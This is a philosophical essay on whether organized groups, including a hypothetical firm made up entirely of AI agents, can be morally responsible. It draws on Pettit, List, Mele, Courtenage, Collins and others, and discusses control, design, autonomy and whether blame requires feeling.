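This worry dates back to at least 1246. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, recounts how Pope Innocent IV called corporate bodies fabricated persons in a document addressed that year to the University of Paris. They had no immortal soul, so the Church could not excommunicate them. Theologians generally took "fabricated" to mean that a university is only a pretend person, but lawyers took it to mean that people had made the university, and thought courts could still punish it.

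In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit traces an argument about control back to Innocent IV and Thomas Aquinas. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a group does, its members do.
2. Members control what they do, including what they do for the group.
3. One and the same action cannot be under the control of both the group and its members.
4. So the group does not control anything it does.

On this argument, a company may have beliefs and goals, and may even judge some of its plans to be wrong, but its judgments never control what happens. Pettit accepts the first premise. He also accepts the second, at least for people, since otherwise employees could escape blame for anything they did at work by saying the company controlled them. So he has to reject the third.

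### The boiling flask

Suppose someone heats a closed glass flask full of water until the water boils and the flask cracks. A particular molecule, or a small cluster of them, struck the glass hard enough to break it. If that molecule had missed, another would have broken the glass soon afterwards, because boiling water contains so many fast molecules. Pettit says that the water's temperature "programs for" the crack, meaning that it ensures that some molecule will break the glass. A full explanation of the crack includes both the temperature and the molecule that broke the glass, and neither rules out the other.

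He thinks companies and their staff are related in a similar way. A company decides to repay a loan and arranges for its treasurer to send the money, or for her deputy to do it if she is ill. The company ensures that someone pays, and the treasurer, who could have refused, makes the payment. On this view, each is responsible for what it controls, so we can blame the company for a bad decision and also blame the treasurer for carrying it out.

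Szigeti, in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, replies that blame requires a different kind of control. On Pettit's account, the temperature doesn't break anything. It only means that if this molecule had missed, another would very probably have caused the crack. Likewise, suppose people with a certain psychological and social profile are so likely to commit some crime that if one of them doesn't, another very probably will. The profile then "programs for" the crime as the temperature does for the crack, but blaming a profile would make no sense.

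An obvious answer is that a company adopts its own policies, whereas nobody with the profile adopted it. Szigeti points out that the company's members did the adopting, so the same question about control arises at that earlier stage. He adds that if the treasurer refuses to pay and her deputy pays instead, the deputy makes his own choice. The company's arrangement made it predictable that someone would pay but didn't force the deputy to do so.

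Szigeti is right about the flask, but a company's decision differs from a statistical profile. Hardly anyone commits a crime because of a profile, whereas the treasurer pays because the company has decided to. If it had decided not to, she would have kept the money in the bank. List understands control in these terms, so that a group controls an action if the group's own beliefs and goals made the difference to whether it happened, and the action wasn't a fluke like a muscle spasm.

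### Too many controllers

Szigeti agrees that causal control of this kind could be enough for blame if the group also met the other conditions. But he thinks it creates a new problem. He considers a theory on which one thing causes another if the second happens when the first does and would not have happened without it. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates and inflation falls, when it would otherwise have stayed high. If one of the officials who voted for the rise had been away, a deputy would have voted the same way. So on this theory, the bank's decision caused inflation to fall, but that official's vote did not.

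If controlling an outcome requires causing it, the bank now has control instead of its officials. Defenders of group responsibility didn't want this result, because they wanted to blame companies as well as employees. The alternative is that the members' contributions make exactly the same difference as the group's decision. But then, Szigeti argues, the group has no causal role beyond that of its members, so there is no basis for giving it blame of its own.

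List's discussion of voting suggests a way to keep the members responsible. If a board of five votes unanimously to sell spoiled food, no single vote made a difference, but it would be absurd to let all five directors off for that reason. List mentions a weaker test, on which a contribution counts if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any three votes were enough to pass the motion, and each vote was a necessary part of some set of three, so each director passes the test. Szigeti could fairly ask why the members should face a weaker test than the group. The answer may be that one can be responsible for something either by causing it alone or by helping to cause it, but this needs more argument than List gives.

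### Members who are not rivals

Pettit contrasts human groups with a swarm of bees. The swarm moves to a new nest only because the bees do, but a bee cannot consider the reasons for and against going along. Bees do not control their flight the way a treasurer controls whether she pays, so they do not prevent the swarm from having that sort of control, and the second premise of the old argument is false in their case.

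It may be false of the delivery firm's AI agents too. They are much more capable than bees, and because they pursue goals and find ways around obstacles, they control what they do as a cat controls its pounce. But blame requires more control than that. Pettit requires that an agent be able to act as its judgment of right and wrong demands, and to do so for that reason. An agent cannot do this if it cannot make such judgments or has no choice about what it does. If the firm's agents are exempt for either reason, none of them has the control that the argument attributes to members, and the argument fails even without the flask example.

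Szigeti's dilemma is also much weaker for an all-AI firm. Taking control away from the members is a serious problem when they are employees who ought to answer for what they did, but exempt agents have no responsibility to lose. The firm also doesn't need control beyond what its agents have between them, since its blame isn't supposed to be an addition to theirs. Szigeti is writing about groups of human beings and doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow, and in this one respect it makes an all-AI firm easier to blame than a firm with human employees, such as Volkswagen.

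However, ruling out the rival candidates for control doesn't show that anyone is in control. When a rider steers a horse through a neighbour's garden, the rider is still to blame, even though the horse decides where to put each hoof. But the delivery firm has members who act like the horse and nobody who acts like the rider. It is more like a team of horses that bolts through the garden without a driver, and the fact that no horse is to blame doesn't show that the team is.

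Someone who wants to blame the firm therefore has to show that the firm itself does what the rider does. List's analogy with the body helps a little. A person's cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, contributes to nearly everything the person does, but the actions belong to the person. List adds that they would still belong to the person if another agent did the cerebellum's work. So the firm's actions can belong to the firm even though agents carry them out. But a person can usually think about whether an action is right, and we still need to know whether the firm has a comparable ability.

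### Does the firm respond to moral reasons?

One way to find out is to change what matters morally, keep everything else the same, and see whether the firm acts differently. Suppose the firm considers two plans with the same risk, saving and legal status. One would endanger volunteer test drivers, and the other pedestrians who know nothing about the danger. Under its original rule, the firm treats the plans alike. It still controls whether the brake checks stop, since they would have continued if it had rejected the proposal. But a thermostat controls the temperature of a room in much the same way, and it isn't to blame if the room is too cold for a baby.

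A firm with the written moral rule would treat the two plans differently, because consent matters under that rule. The firm that combines predictions of protest with its other findings might respond to unfairness as well.

But it also matters why the firm responds. If it drops unfair plans only because protests cost it money, it will adopt them again when protests cost it little. One could test this by changing the cost of protests while keeping the unfairness the same. If the firm goes back to neglecting the quiet streets, it was responding to the cost. Many human companies would also fail this test, but their directors are at least able to care about unfairness for its own sake.

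The firm might instead judge correctly that a plan is wrong and then fail to act on its judgment. Pettit imagines a company that says it knows selling toxic food is wrong but can't police its employees. He replies that a company nearly always has the resources to set up the monitoring it needs. The excuse may therefore work once or twice while the company gets organized, but not for years. An all-AI firm could compare its orders with the depot's records every night and replace any agent that ignored an order. If only the founders can set up such checks, though, the firm can't be at fault for lacking them, and we have to ask what the founders controlled.

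Agents that are exempt because they have no choice raise a further difficulty. The hospital seems to have control that its three advisers lack. They cannot help what they say, but whether the hospital cancels a trial depends on moral judgments about the trial. Pettit's account supports this, since he thinks the relevant capacity is a disposition to respond reliably to such judgments and doesn't require an uncaused act of will.

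But if the advisers had no choice because earlier causes settled what they would say, the hospital may have had no choice either, since the same causes settled what it would do. List would say that the hospital could still have approved the trial, because its procedure allowed either result. By that standard, an AI agent whose program allows either answer seems to have a choice too, so it is no longer exempt on this ground. It is therefore hard to claim that AI agents lack choice merely because their programming determines what they do, while a firm made up of them has a choice. It makes more sense to say that the firm has a choice and its agents don't if the agents lack it for a narrower reason, such as a compulsion to speak their minds or to obey every order. A company can be free of a compulsion that affects each of its members, just as a choir can sing without a pause although every singer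 has to breathe.

### How much do back-up members help?

Pettit's account relies on someone else stepping in when a member fails. Suppose the delivery firm decides to bring back the brake checks and gives the job to an agent that carries out such decisions with probability 0.9. If it fails, a second agent tries, and if that one fails, a third does, each with the same chance of success. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the two backups raise the firm's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.999.

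Now suppose the agents are copies of one model, and an instruction that confuses one confuses them all. They fail together, so the back-ups don't help, and the firm succeeds with probability 0.9. Over a thousand decisions, it can expect about a hundred failures instead of one.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that all the copies fail together on one job in twenty, that their other failures are independent, and that each copy succeeds nine times in ten overall. The firm then succeeds about 95% of the time, and adding a hundred more copies would not raise this. If a firm's records show that its agents tend to fail together, and it relied on the back-ups anyway, it has a poor excuse.

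With independent back-ups, the firm's decision affects what happens much more than the state of any one agent does, as with the flask. The firm's control is better measured by how much its decision changes the probability of an outcome than by how likely the decision is to succeed. Suppose the brake checks stop with probability 0.999 if the firm decides to stop them and 0.02 if it decides to keep them. The difference is 0.979, so the firm has a great deal of control. But if the agents dislike the checks and would drop them whatever the firm decided, the checks might stop with probability 0.999 either way, and the firm would have no control over them.

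Even this figure doesn't measure whether the firm decided well, since back-ups are as useful for stopping the checks as for restoring them. In a human company, some of the failures will be refusals. A dispatcher might refuse to send out vans with unchecked brakes, but the company can then ask someone else. The back-ups that give the company so much control therefore also make each dispatcher's conscience matter less. If each of three dispatchers would refuse one such order in ten, independently of the others, all three will refuse only one order in a thousand.

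Copies are different, because if one would refuse an order on moral grounds, the others probably would too, so the firm can't get around the first refusal by asking another copy. The similarity that makes copies poor back-ups could therefore make them better at stopping bad decisions, if they can recognize one. If the agents can't judge right and wrong, none of their failures is a moral refusal.

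### Bypassing a member's agency

A company that goes around one dispatcher by asking another doesn't bypass the agency of the one who agrees. Bypassing someone's agency means getting them to do something without going through their own judgment about whether to do it. A manager who persuades or pays a dispatcher to send out a van gives her a reason to do it. Even a threat gives her a reason, though it may also give her an excuse. A manager who hypnotizes her bypasses her agency, and most people would then blame the manager and not her. On Pettit's account, companies control their staff without bypassing anyone's agency, which is why the staff can still be to blame.

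Bees don't have views about moving, so a signal that sends a bee to a new nest doesn't override any opinion of its own.

AI agents fall somewhere between people and bees. If the delivery firm tells an agent that a van's brakes are worn, the agent can take this into account and change its plan. The firm could also delete the agent's memory of the brakes, or retrain it to have a different goal. Either change would bypass its agency in List's sense, since it has beliefs and goals of its own, but not any moral agency, because an exempt agent has none.

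Written instructions are harder to classify. The agent on the message board that gave in to another's plea may have treated the plea as a reason, but a different agent might follow whatever instruction it received last. One test is whether the agent ever weighs an instruction against something else and declines to follow it. If it never does, giving it an instruction is more like guiding someone's hand than persuading them.

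A company that bypasses an employee's agency takes over blame that might otherwise have been hers. If the agent is exempt, there is no blame to take over, but the firm may damage its own ability to judge. Suppose one of the firm's agents can tell right from wrong and is exempt only because it has no choice about what it does. The agent keeps reporting that it is wrong to stop the brake checks, and the firm retrains it until the reports stop. The firm still controls its vans as well as before, but it has lost the part of itself that could see what was wrong. If the firm understood the reports when it silenced them, it is in much the same position as de Haan's drunk driver, and people can blame it for what it does afterwards.

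## Does having been designed rule a collective of AI agents out?

If the delivery firm retrains one of its agents until it stops objecting, the firm bypasses that agent's judgment. But developers had trained the agent before the firm used it, and the founders chose the firm's purpose and wrote its rule. So other people settled what the firm wants and how it decides before it had any say. Perhaps that frees the firm from blame, as hypnosis frees the dispatcher.

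Someone who raises this objection can grant that the firm now understands fairness, acts on its judgments and answers objections sensibly, and still hold that it acquired these abilities in the wrong way.

### Ann and Beth

The objection draws on a 1995 story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean can't persuade Beth to live like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

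Mele holds that Ann is autonomous, meaning she governs herself, and that Beth is not. Their minds are now alike in every relevant way, so the difference must lie in their pasts.

Mele also gives a more exact condition, on which a value is authentically an agent's own only if the agent is not under compulsion to hold it or arranged the compulsion itself. An agent is under compulsion to hold a value if its psychology prevents it from doing anything that would let it give up or greatly weaken that value. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes for good has arranged her own compulsion. The condition also covers agents who never had any other values. If a devil created someone with certain values already fixed, there would be no earlier mind to bypass, but Mele would still say that the person holds those values under compulsion.

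None of List's three conditions for being fit to be held responsible concerns the past. He mentions brainwashing only as something that may leave people without information they need. Beth has all the information she needs, so by his conditions she seems to be as responsible as Ann. Harry Frankfurt was willing to accept results like this. According to Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Frankfurt thought that responsibility depends on what sort of people we are, however we came to be that way. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that Beth is as responsible as Ann.

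### From groups to robots

Hakli and Mäkelä start with groups of people. People set up a group for a purpose of their own, and that purpose becomes the core of the group's values. The group can reflect on those values only through the procedure they give it. It may reach a conclusion that none of them holds, as in Pettit's table, but only because they wanted a group that decides in this way. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that such a group is not autonomous and that it would be unfair to hold it responsible in its own right.

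Hakli and Mäkelä accept that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a human group always remains under its members' control, whereas a robot can eventually act without anyone's continuous control. So for robots they rely on Mele. Most arguments against robot responsibility rest on something robots lack, such as emotions, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that the engineers succeed, and imagine a robot that is conscious, has feelings and reflects critically on its values. They still deny that it is responsible, because engineers gave it its character, and they think this is closer to what the dean did to Beth in Mele's example than to the way people normally acquire their values.

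Hakli and Mäkelä think it makes no difference if the robot learns from experience, because it needs a goal before it will do anything, including learn. The goal might be to maximize a reward function, which scores the robot's results. The engineers choose the function and the robot can't get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, brings him up to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, begins to feel uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot.

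Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, make the same argument about robots and extend it to groups that combine robots with people. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to an all-AI firm, because its founders designed the organization and other engineers designed every member.

The claim about reward functions fits today's language models less well than it may seem. Developers train these models with rewards, but a model normally receives none once it is in use. It keeps the dispositions it acquired in training, and it may be able to give up some more easily than others.

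A more serious difficulty is that people also have desires they never chose and can't get rid of, such as the desire to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion need not come from an agent, so they can't exempt these desires just because evolution produced them. They reply that outside causes shape everyone, but robots acquire their characters through the wrong kind of cause. Gudmunsen objects that this only restates what they need to show. They need to identify a difference between the histories of engineered agents and ordinary people that explains why only the engineered agents are exempt from blame.

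### Courtenage's argument

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, offers an argument that excludes machines without excluding companies. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Covertly manipulating what an agent wants frees the agent from responsibility, if the manipulation is total.
2. Designing an artificial entity is like covertly manipulating it, because the design settles what it wants and how it chooses.
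3. Companies and machines are both artificial entities.
4. A company's will depends partly on its human members, whose free will is not subject to the company's design.
5. So the manipulation of a company is only partial, and a company can be responsible.
6. A machine has no such members, so the manipulation of a machine is total.
7. So a machine is not responsible for anything it does, unless its design is weak enough to leave it free.

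The first step concerns what an agent wants, not what options it has. Courtenage imagines someone who secretly ensures that a man can act only in ways that hurt a third person. The man can still choose between ruining the victim's reputation and emptying their bank account. He may be to blame, since he may be doing exactly what he wants. The case would be different if someone had altered his mind so that he couldn't conceive of doing anything else.

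Courtenage defends the second step by arguing that people design a machine to achieve their own goals and want to be confident that it will. They couldn't be if the design left the machine free to want something else. For example, a program that sorts faces into likely liars and others can't decide to add a category for the faces it likes.

The fourth step keeps companies from being ruled out. A board can add environmental goals to a company's articles because the directors themselves care about the environment. A machine's users and developers can revise the machine too, but they are not parts of it, so Courtenage denies that their freedom becomes the machine's.

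Courtenage compares companies with single machines and doesn't discuss a company whose members are all machines. But the delivery firm clearly doesn't qualify for the exception in the fourth step, because although it has members, designers decided what those members want. On this argument, a group inherits its freedom from its members, so the founders can't supply it by adding a monthly review or a better rule.

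An imagined case supports this. The founder of a bank secretly brainwashes every employee to care only about making him rich, and the bank then cheats its customers. It would be strange to blame the bank as well as the founder, even though the bank has a board, a procedure for making decisions and directors who know what fraud is.

However, the founder of that bank planned everything it does, whereas the delivery firm might have agents from three developers who have never heard of one another, and founders who know little about any of them. None of these people wanted the firm to stop checking brakes, and perhaps none could have predicted it. A group can adopt an aim that nobody gave it, just as it can adopt a conclusion that all its members reject. Courtenage describes one way for a group to be free of its design, which is to have free members, but doesn't show that it is the only way.

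The exception for weak design might also allow a collective of AI agents to be responsible. Courtenage's example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the happy people it meets. There may be a threshold beyond which such a robot is free enough to be responsible, though Courtenage doesn't say where it is. If all three of the firm's agents were beyond it, the firm could inherit their freedom, but then they might well be fit to be held responsible themselves. An agent can do many different things without being weakly designed, just as a butler who can cook, drive and keep accounts may have no aim except to please his employer.

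### Designers and parents

List compares designers with the parents of adult children, which suggests that an agent can be responsible even though others shaped it. Courtenage could answer that parents don't write a specification, and that a child who doesn't turn out as they hoped is not defective. That is true of most parents, but some have definite plans for how their children should turn out.

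Suppose a woman's parents trained her from infancy to be so honest that she can't bring herself to cheat anyone. She never chose this value and can't give it up. Mele extends his condition to agents whose values someone engineers before they have any control over their own minds, and she seems to be such an agent. Yet most people would praise her if she returned a wallet full of cash, and it would be odd to say that her honesty belongs to her parents.

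Good parents explain themselves and eventually let the child disagree, so one could say that bringing up a child isn't engineering. But many parents do neither, and their children are usually still responsible as adults. Gudmunsen accepts that the argument implies that some people are not responsible. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth will probably lack autonomy in so much of what they do that they are not responsible in general. An ordinary upbringing takes away autonomy only in particular habits and tastes.

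Drawing the line here is reasonable for people, but it makes excluding AI agents a matter of degree. An agent whose developers gave it a few general values and left it to work out the rest might be more like the child of ordinary parents than the child of the cult.

Mele is more open to designed agents being responsible than the use of his condition against robots suggests. In a later story, which Gudmunsen discusses, a being called Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She puts together a zygote, atom by atom, so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled, and he deliberates before doing it. Mele thinks that anyone who believes people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine all their actions should count Ernie as responsible too. In a deterministic universe,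 he sees no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how anyone else's did.

One can consistently excuse Beth but not Ernie, because the brainwashers destroyed values that Beth had worked out for herself, and Ernie had none to destroy. Nothing in the story suggests that Ernie can't change his values, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä's robot can't change its reward function. If that is the important difference, the robot's inability to revise its reward function now matters more than the fact that someone designed it. One could find out whether the delivery firm can revise its aims by examining the firm as it is today.

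### Groups that nobody designed

On Gudmunsen's account, an agent is not autonomous in doing something if the causal source of its action is what another agent did. The causal source is the earlier cause on which the action depends most reliably across many changes in circumstances. When someone goes home after work, the source is normally their own decision, because they would have stayed out if they had decided to, whatever the weather and whoever had phoned. But if Diana plans Ernie's whole life, her planning is the source of what he does, so Gudmunsen disagrees with Mele and denies that Ernie is responsible. The other agent need not have intended the result, so the developers of the firm's agents can't show that the firm is autonomous just by pointing out that they never thought about brakes.

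Gudmunsen thinks present AI systems are not autonomous by this standard, but that a designed agent could be if its actions had a source other than a designer's act. Chance is not a promising source. A designer who picks an agent's desires at random from a list still wrote the list, and desires picked without such limits would probably not make a coherent agent. Intending the agent to be free is not enough either, because the designer still chooses its parts, which determine what it can do. Gudmunsen compares such a designer to Daedalus, who gave Icarus wings made with wax.

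Gudmunsen has more hope for agents that evolve. List also mentions systems that might evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer. Somebody would presumably have to set up that environment, though, and if they also decided in detail which agents survive, they would be shaping the agents much as breeders shape dogs. Gudmunsen suspects that the designer is still the source in most of today's methods called evolutionary.

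Hakli and Mäkelä can't easily accept even a truly evolved agent as autonomous, since they think natural causes can compel too. Mele takes a similar view of a version of Beth who flies through a strange electrical field that affects her as the brainwashers did. Gudmunsen says that this Beth remains autonomous, because no agent changed her. If natural causes can take away autonomy, it is hard to explain why evolution hasn't taken away everyone's. But if only agents can take it away, Beth's responsibility depends on whether someone switched on the field, even though this makes no difference to her or to what she can do afterwards.

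Developers trained every agent on the message board, but nobody designed the collective or its conventions. If a group like that adopted a decision procedure and so became a group agent, Courtenage could still say that it has no free members. On Gudmunsen's account, one would have to ask how far its actions depend on the agents' training and how far on what they agreed among themselves. Their training would probably be the source of the group's actions if similar agents always formed much the same collective with much the same aims, but probably not if they formed a peaceful library one time and a gang of hackers the next, depending on which messages came first.

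But a collective whose aims depend on which message came first isn't governing itself either, because its aims were set by luck rather than by its designers. To be autonomous in a sense that matters for blame, it would also have to be able to examine the aims it ended up with and decide whether to keep them.

### A firm that rewrites its own rules

De Haan points out that a collective's constitution is easier to change than a person's, and that a collective can therefore lose its moral competence through its own actions. Companies change their constitutions when they amend their articles. A collective might, for example, ban moral questions, or reorganize so that evidence of harm no longer reaches the people who decide. De Haan imagines an intelligence agency that sends every worry about privacy to an office with no influence on what the agency does. Some of these changes can happen without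 anyone intending them.

Once such a collective recovers, people can blame it for what it did in the meantime, as they can blame the drunk driver, even for harm it never planned. De Haan's example is a man who hypnotizes himself into robbing a bank and shoots a teller while in the trance. A collective can always recover because someone can change its constitution back, whereas a person might damage their own mind permanently. De Haan adds that collectives have a duty to keep their moral faculties in working order. So even a company that lost its competence through a careless reorganization can be to blame for what followed, though perhaps less than one that did it on purpose.

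In this way a collective can acquire a history of its own, because its later state results from its own earlier actions. This also fits Mele's condition, since a compulsion that an agent arranges for itself doesn't count against that agent.

But de Haan's argument requires the collective to have been competent before it made the change. If its designers made it amoral and have since died, he thinks some members may be to blame for not reforming it, but exempt members can't be to blame for that. Because he ties a group's abilities to its members', no new constitution would enable the delivery firm to judge right and wrong if none of its agents can.

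Suppose the firm can make moral judgments and revises its rule in light of what it learns. Courtenage denies that a machine can escape its original manipulation this way, because it has to use its original design to decide what to change, then use the result to decide on the next change, and so on. The same reasoning should apply to a firm made up of machines.

A teenager who begins to question her parents' values is in a similar position, because she does it with ideas about fairness and evidence that she mostly got from them and from her teachers. Nobody can set aside everything they have been given and choose their values from nothing. If she can still make her values her own, the fact that revision has to start somewhere doesn't show that the firm can't. Courtenage may answer that the teenager has free will and the firm's agents do not. But the argument then depends on an unexplained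 difference between people and machines, and it is no longer enough to point out that somebody designed the firm.

Some revisions do leave the designers in charge. Suppose the founders tell the firm to maximize profit and let it change everything else. After fifty revisions, none of the other original rules is left, but every revision passed because it raised profits. If the founders had told the firm to deliver as fast as possible, the fifty revisions would have been quite different, so the founders' choice still explains most of what the firm does.

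It would be different if the firm could also revise its main aim, and came to put safety ahead of profit after years of accidents and arguments with residents. To test whether this change was the firm's own doing, we could set up ten such firms, each with a different founding aim, give them similar experiences, and see which aims they end up with. If nearly all of them came to put safety first, the founding aims would explain very little. The firms would also need agents from different developers, because if they all used copies of one model, the model's training might explain why they agreed.

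Even this would show only that the founders and developers no longer determined the firms' aims. The firms might all have found that accidents are bad for business, or they might have given in to whoever complained most. A firm makes an aim its own by considering the reasons for and against it, so revising its aims can make them its own only if it can already judge those reasons.

The objection from design is therefore strongest when the firm is new. If the firm stops the brake checks in its first week, applying a rule it has never had a chance to question, it is natural to hold the people who wrote the rule responsible instead. Somebody else's having written the rule is a much weaker excuse if the firm has had five years to change it, understood the residents' objections and decided each time to keep it.

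## Does blame require feeling, and can a group have it only through its members?

Suppose the delivery firm has kept its rule for those five years, knowing why the residents object. Even so, perhaps nothing in the firm feels anything about the people in hospital. We expect a driver who injures someone through carelessness to feel terrible about it, and many people would find it odd to blame a being that could never feel that way.

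Feeling requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be in a certain state, such as having a toothache. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) distinguishes this kind of experience from awareness, which only requires having information and being able to use it. The FBI can be aware of a suspect's address, and the delivery firm can be aware that its brakes are worn. Philosophers disagree about whether a group also needs experience before it can be to blame.

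### Collins's argument

Collins thinks it does. Her point about complex machines is the start of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The complex machines that exist now can meet List and Pettit's three conditions for blame.
2. Those machines are not to blame for anything.
3. So blame requires something more than the three conditions.
4. What the machines lack is something like sentience, the capacity to feel.
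5. Organized groups can be to blame.
6. So groups must have something like sentience too, and they get it from their members.

The first step depends on what moral understanding is. Alison Hills says it involves giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral inferences, while Paulina Sliwa says it is a high degree of moral knowledge. If a company can have either because of how it works and behaves, Collins sees no reason to deny that a machine can. She limits her claim to the machines of her time and sets aside far more sophisticated ones. Language models have since become much better at moral questions, which supports the first step but does little for the fourth, because giving better answers is not the same as having feelings.

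She gives three reasons for thinking that sentience is what the machines lack. The first comes from Robert Sparrow, who asked in 2007 who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He thought the weapon could not be to blame, because whoever is to blame could deserve punishment, punishment has to make the one punished suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering. The second is that blame serves to make wrongdoers feel remorse, so a being that cannot feel remorse is not a proper target for it. The third comes from David Shoemaker, who argues that only a being capable of sincere remorse can be forgiven, and that we can blame only what we could forgive.

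Collins therefore adds a fourth condition, the capacity for what she calls moral self-awareness. An entity has this when it both grasps and feels that it has done wrong, is doing wrong or will do wrong. Suppose a driver reads that the driver of van 12 hit a cyclist, and thinks how wrong that was, without realizing that she was driving van 12. She has a moral belief, but she doesn't recognize that it is about her. If she then learns the truth but says "I did wrong" as she might repeat a phone number, the feeling is still missing. The new condition requires the capacity for that feeling, which is the felt part of guilt, remorse or regret.

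### How a company could feel guilty

A company has no nervous system, but its employees do. Collins (2022), in *I, Volkswagen*, argues that an employee can be the place where a company's moral self-awareness occurs. The employee has to be aware that "this first-personal agent" did wrong, where the phrase refers to the company, and the awareness has to meet four conditions:

- It falls within the remit of the employee's role.
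- The employee has it because of that role.
- The employee has it while performing the role.
- The employee has it while adopting the company's point of view, which means thinking from the company's beliefs and goals and not from her own.

Suppose a safety manager at Volkswagen, whose job includes considering harm to the public, reads the true emissions figures at her desk, thinks "we did this to people", and feels guilty. On this account, Volkswagen feels guilty. If she lies awake that night wishing she had resigned years ago, that guilt is hers alone.

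Most of what employees feel never becomes the company's feeling. Collins excludes ordinary hunger, because few jobs dictate when to eat, and because hunger is a mere feeling, with no belief or value that the company could supply. But when a university falls in the international rankings, a lecturer who privately doesn't care may still feel humiliated at work, because the university has a culture in which staff are expected to care. The university's values explain why the fall matters, so the humiliation belongs to the university.

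Collins accepts that the only feeling here occurs in the lecturer. She compares this with speech, where a company can make a statement even though only its spokesperson's mouth moves. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, she adds that members are material parts of an organization, which inherits feeling from them as a motorbike inherits its colour from its engine and wheels. The organization contributes the role and the point of view, and without them the feeling would not be guilt about what the organization did.

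On this view, if none of the delivery firm's agents can feel anything, the firm has no feeling to inherit from them, so it stays exempt from blame however well the founders organize it. The founders could appoint an AI agent as conscience officer and make remorse part of the job, but the agent could only report that the firm had done wrong, without feeling remorse.

### Whose guilt is it?

In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler doubts that a company can borrow feelings in this way. Leffler thinks companies resemble philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like people but experience nothing. Companies process information and pursue aims, but they can't experience any of their states, so they only mimic having beliefs and desires. When an employee feels guilty on a company's behalf, only the employee has the experience.

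Leffler also objects that if companies felt fear or shame through their staff, those feelings should matter as much as other human feelings do, and we would have to be careful not to punish companies too harshly, which we aren't. Most people would see nothing wrong with closing a coal company that polluted more than its share and spread lies about the climate, but it would be monstrous to kill a man who had done the same damage by driving a huge car and spreading the same lies.

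This objection is weaker than it looks. People do care how the staff feel when a company closes, even if they think the closure is right. Collins also allows that individuals' feelings may matter more than a group's, or be more numerous, so closing a company could be far less serious than killing someone even if the company feels a little.

The simpler objection is harder to answer because it also threatens Collins's reasons for requiring feeling. Sparrow argued that the guilty party must be able to suffer. If Volkswagen suffers, the suffering takes place in the safety manager, who may have joined after the cheating stopped. It would be strange to say that Volkswagen got what it deserved because an innocent woman feels awful. Collins can reply that the woman suffers as a part of Volkswagen and not as a private person, but the guilt hurts her either way. Her feeling may make it true in some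 sense that the company feels guilty, but probably not in the sense Sparrow's argument needs.

One can accept that companies are zombies and still think they can be to blame. Leffler says the argument leaves their status as moral agents "mostly untouched", because states that work like understanding or regret might be enough. Where a company lacks even these, Leffler thinks we may have good reason to blame it "bluffingly", as parents scold a small child for eating a sweet the child couldn't resist. The scolding may improve the child's behaviour, but the child doesn't deserve it. Bluffing could be a sensible way to treat the delivery firm too, but it wouldn't show whether the firm is fit to be held responsible.

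### Moral agents that feel nothing

Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any ability except consciousness, and argues that the robot could still be a moral agent. Four abilities seem to matter most for moral agency.

The first is to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. She also doesn't need any special feeling to want a marker to write on a whiteboard.

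The second is to have moral concepts. Pain is the hard case, because a being that has never felt pain lacks part of the concept of pain. It could still know what causes pain, how pain changes people's behaviour, that people try to avoid it, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know what one ought to do, and compares the robot to a blind person, who can have the concept of red without having seen it.

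The third is to respond to moral reasons, which involves noticing the relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and acting differently when the facts are different. Feelings help people do this, but they also hinder it, as when fear or self-interest makes it hard to do the right thing. The last is moral understanding. Here Semler also relies on Hills, who lists abilities such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

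Collins and Semler both think that something without feelings could meet the usual standards for moral understanding, but they disagree about whether it could then be to blame.

Carissa Véliz argues, against views like Semler's, that a competent moral agent must have some sense of pleasure and pain, even if it has not felt every kind. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like, so their own experience can't explain their understanding. This reply is not fully convincing. Someone who worries about octopuses may be drawing on her own pain from burns and broken bones, and the example may show only that having felt some kinds of pain is enough to understand why it is wrong to cause kinds one can't imagine. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, because no being yet known has moral understanding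 without any consciousness. The argument is meant to put the burden of proof on those who think that feeling is necessary.

Semler's argument is meant to allow for moral agents that contain no consciousness at all. Defenders of group responsibility often say that companies are moral agents without being conscious, but every company they have in mind is made up of conscious people, and a sceptic can say that it is a moral agent only because of them. If Semler's argument works, the delivery firm may still be exempt from blame because it understands too little or can't control what it does, but not because it lacks feeling.

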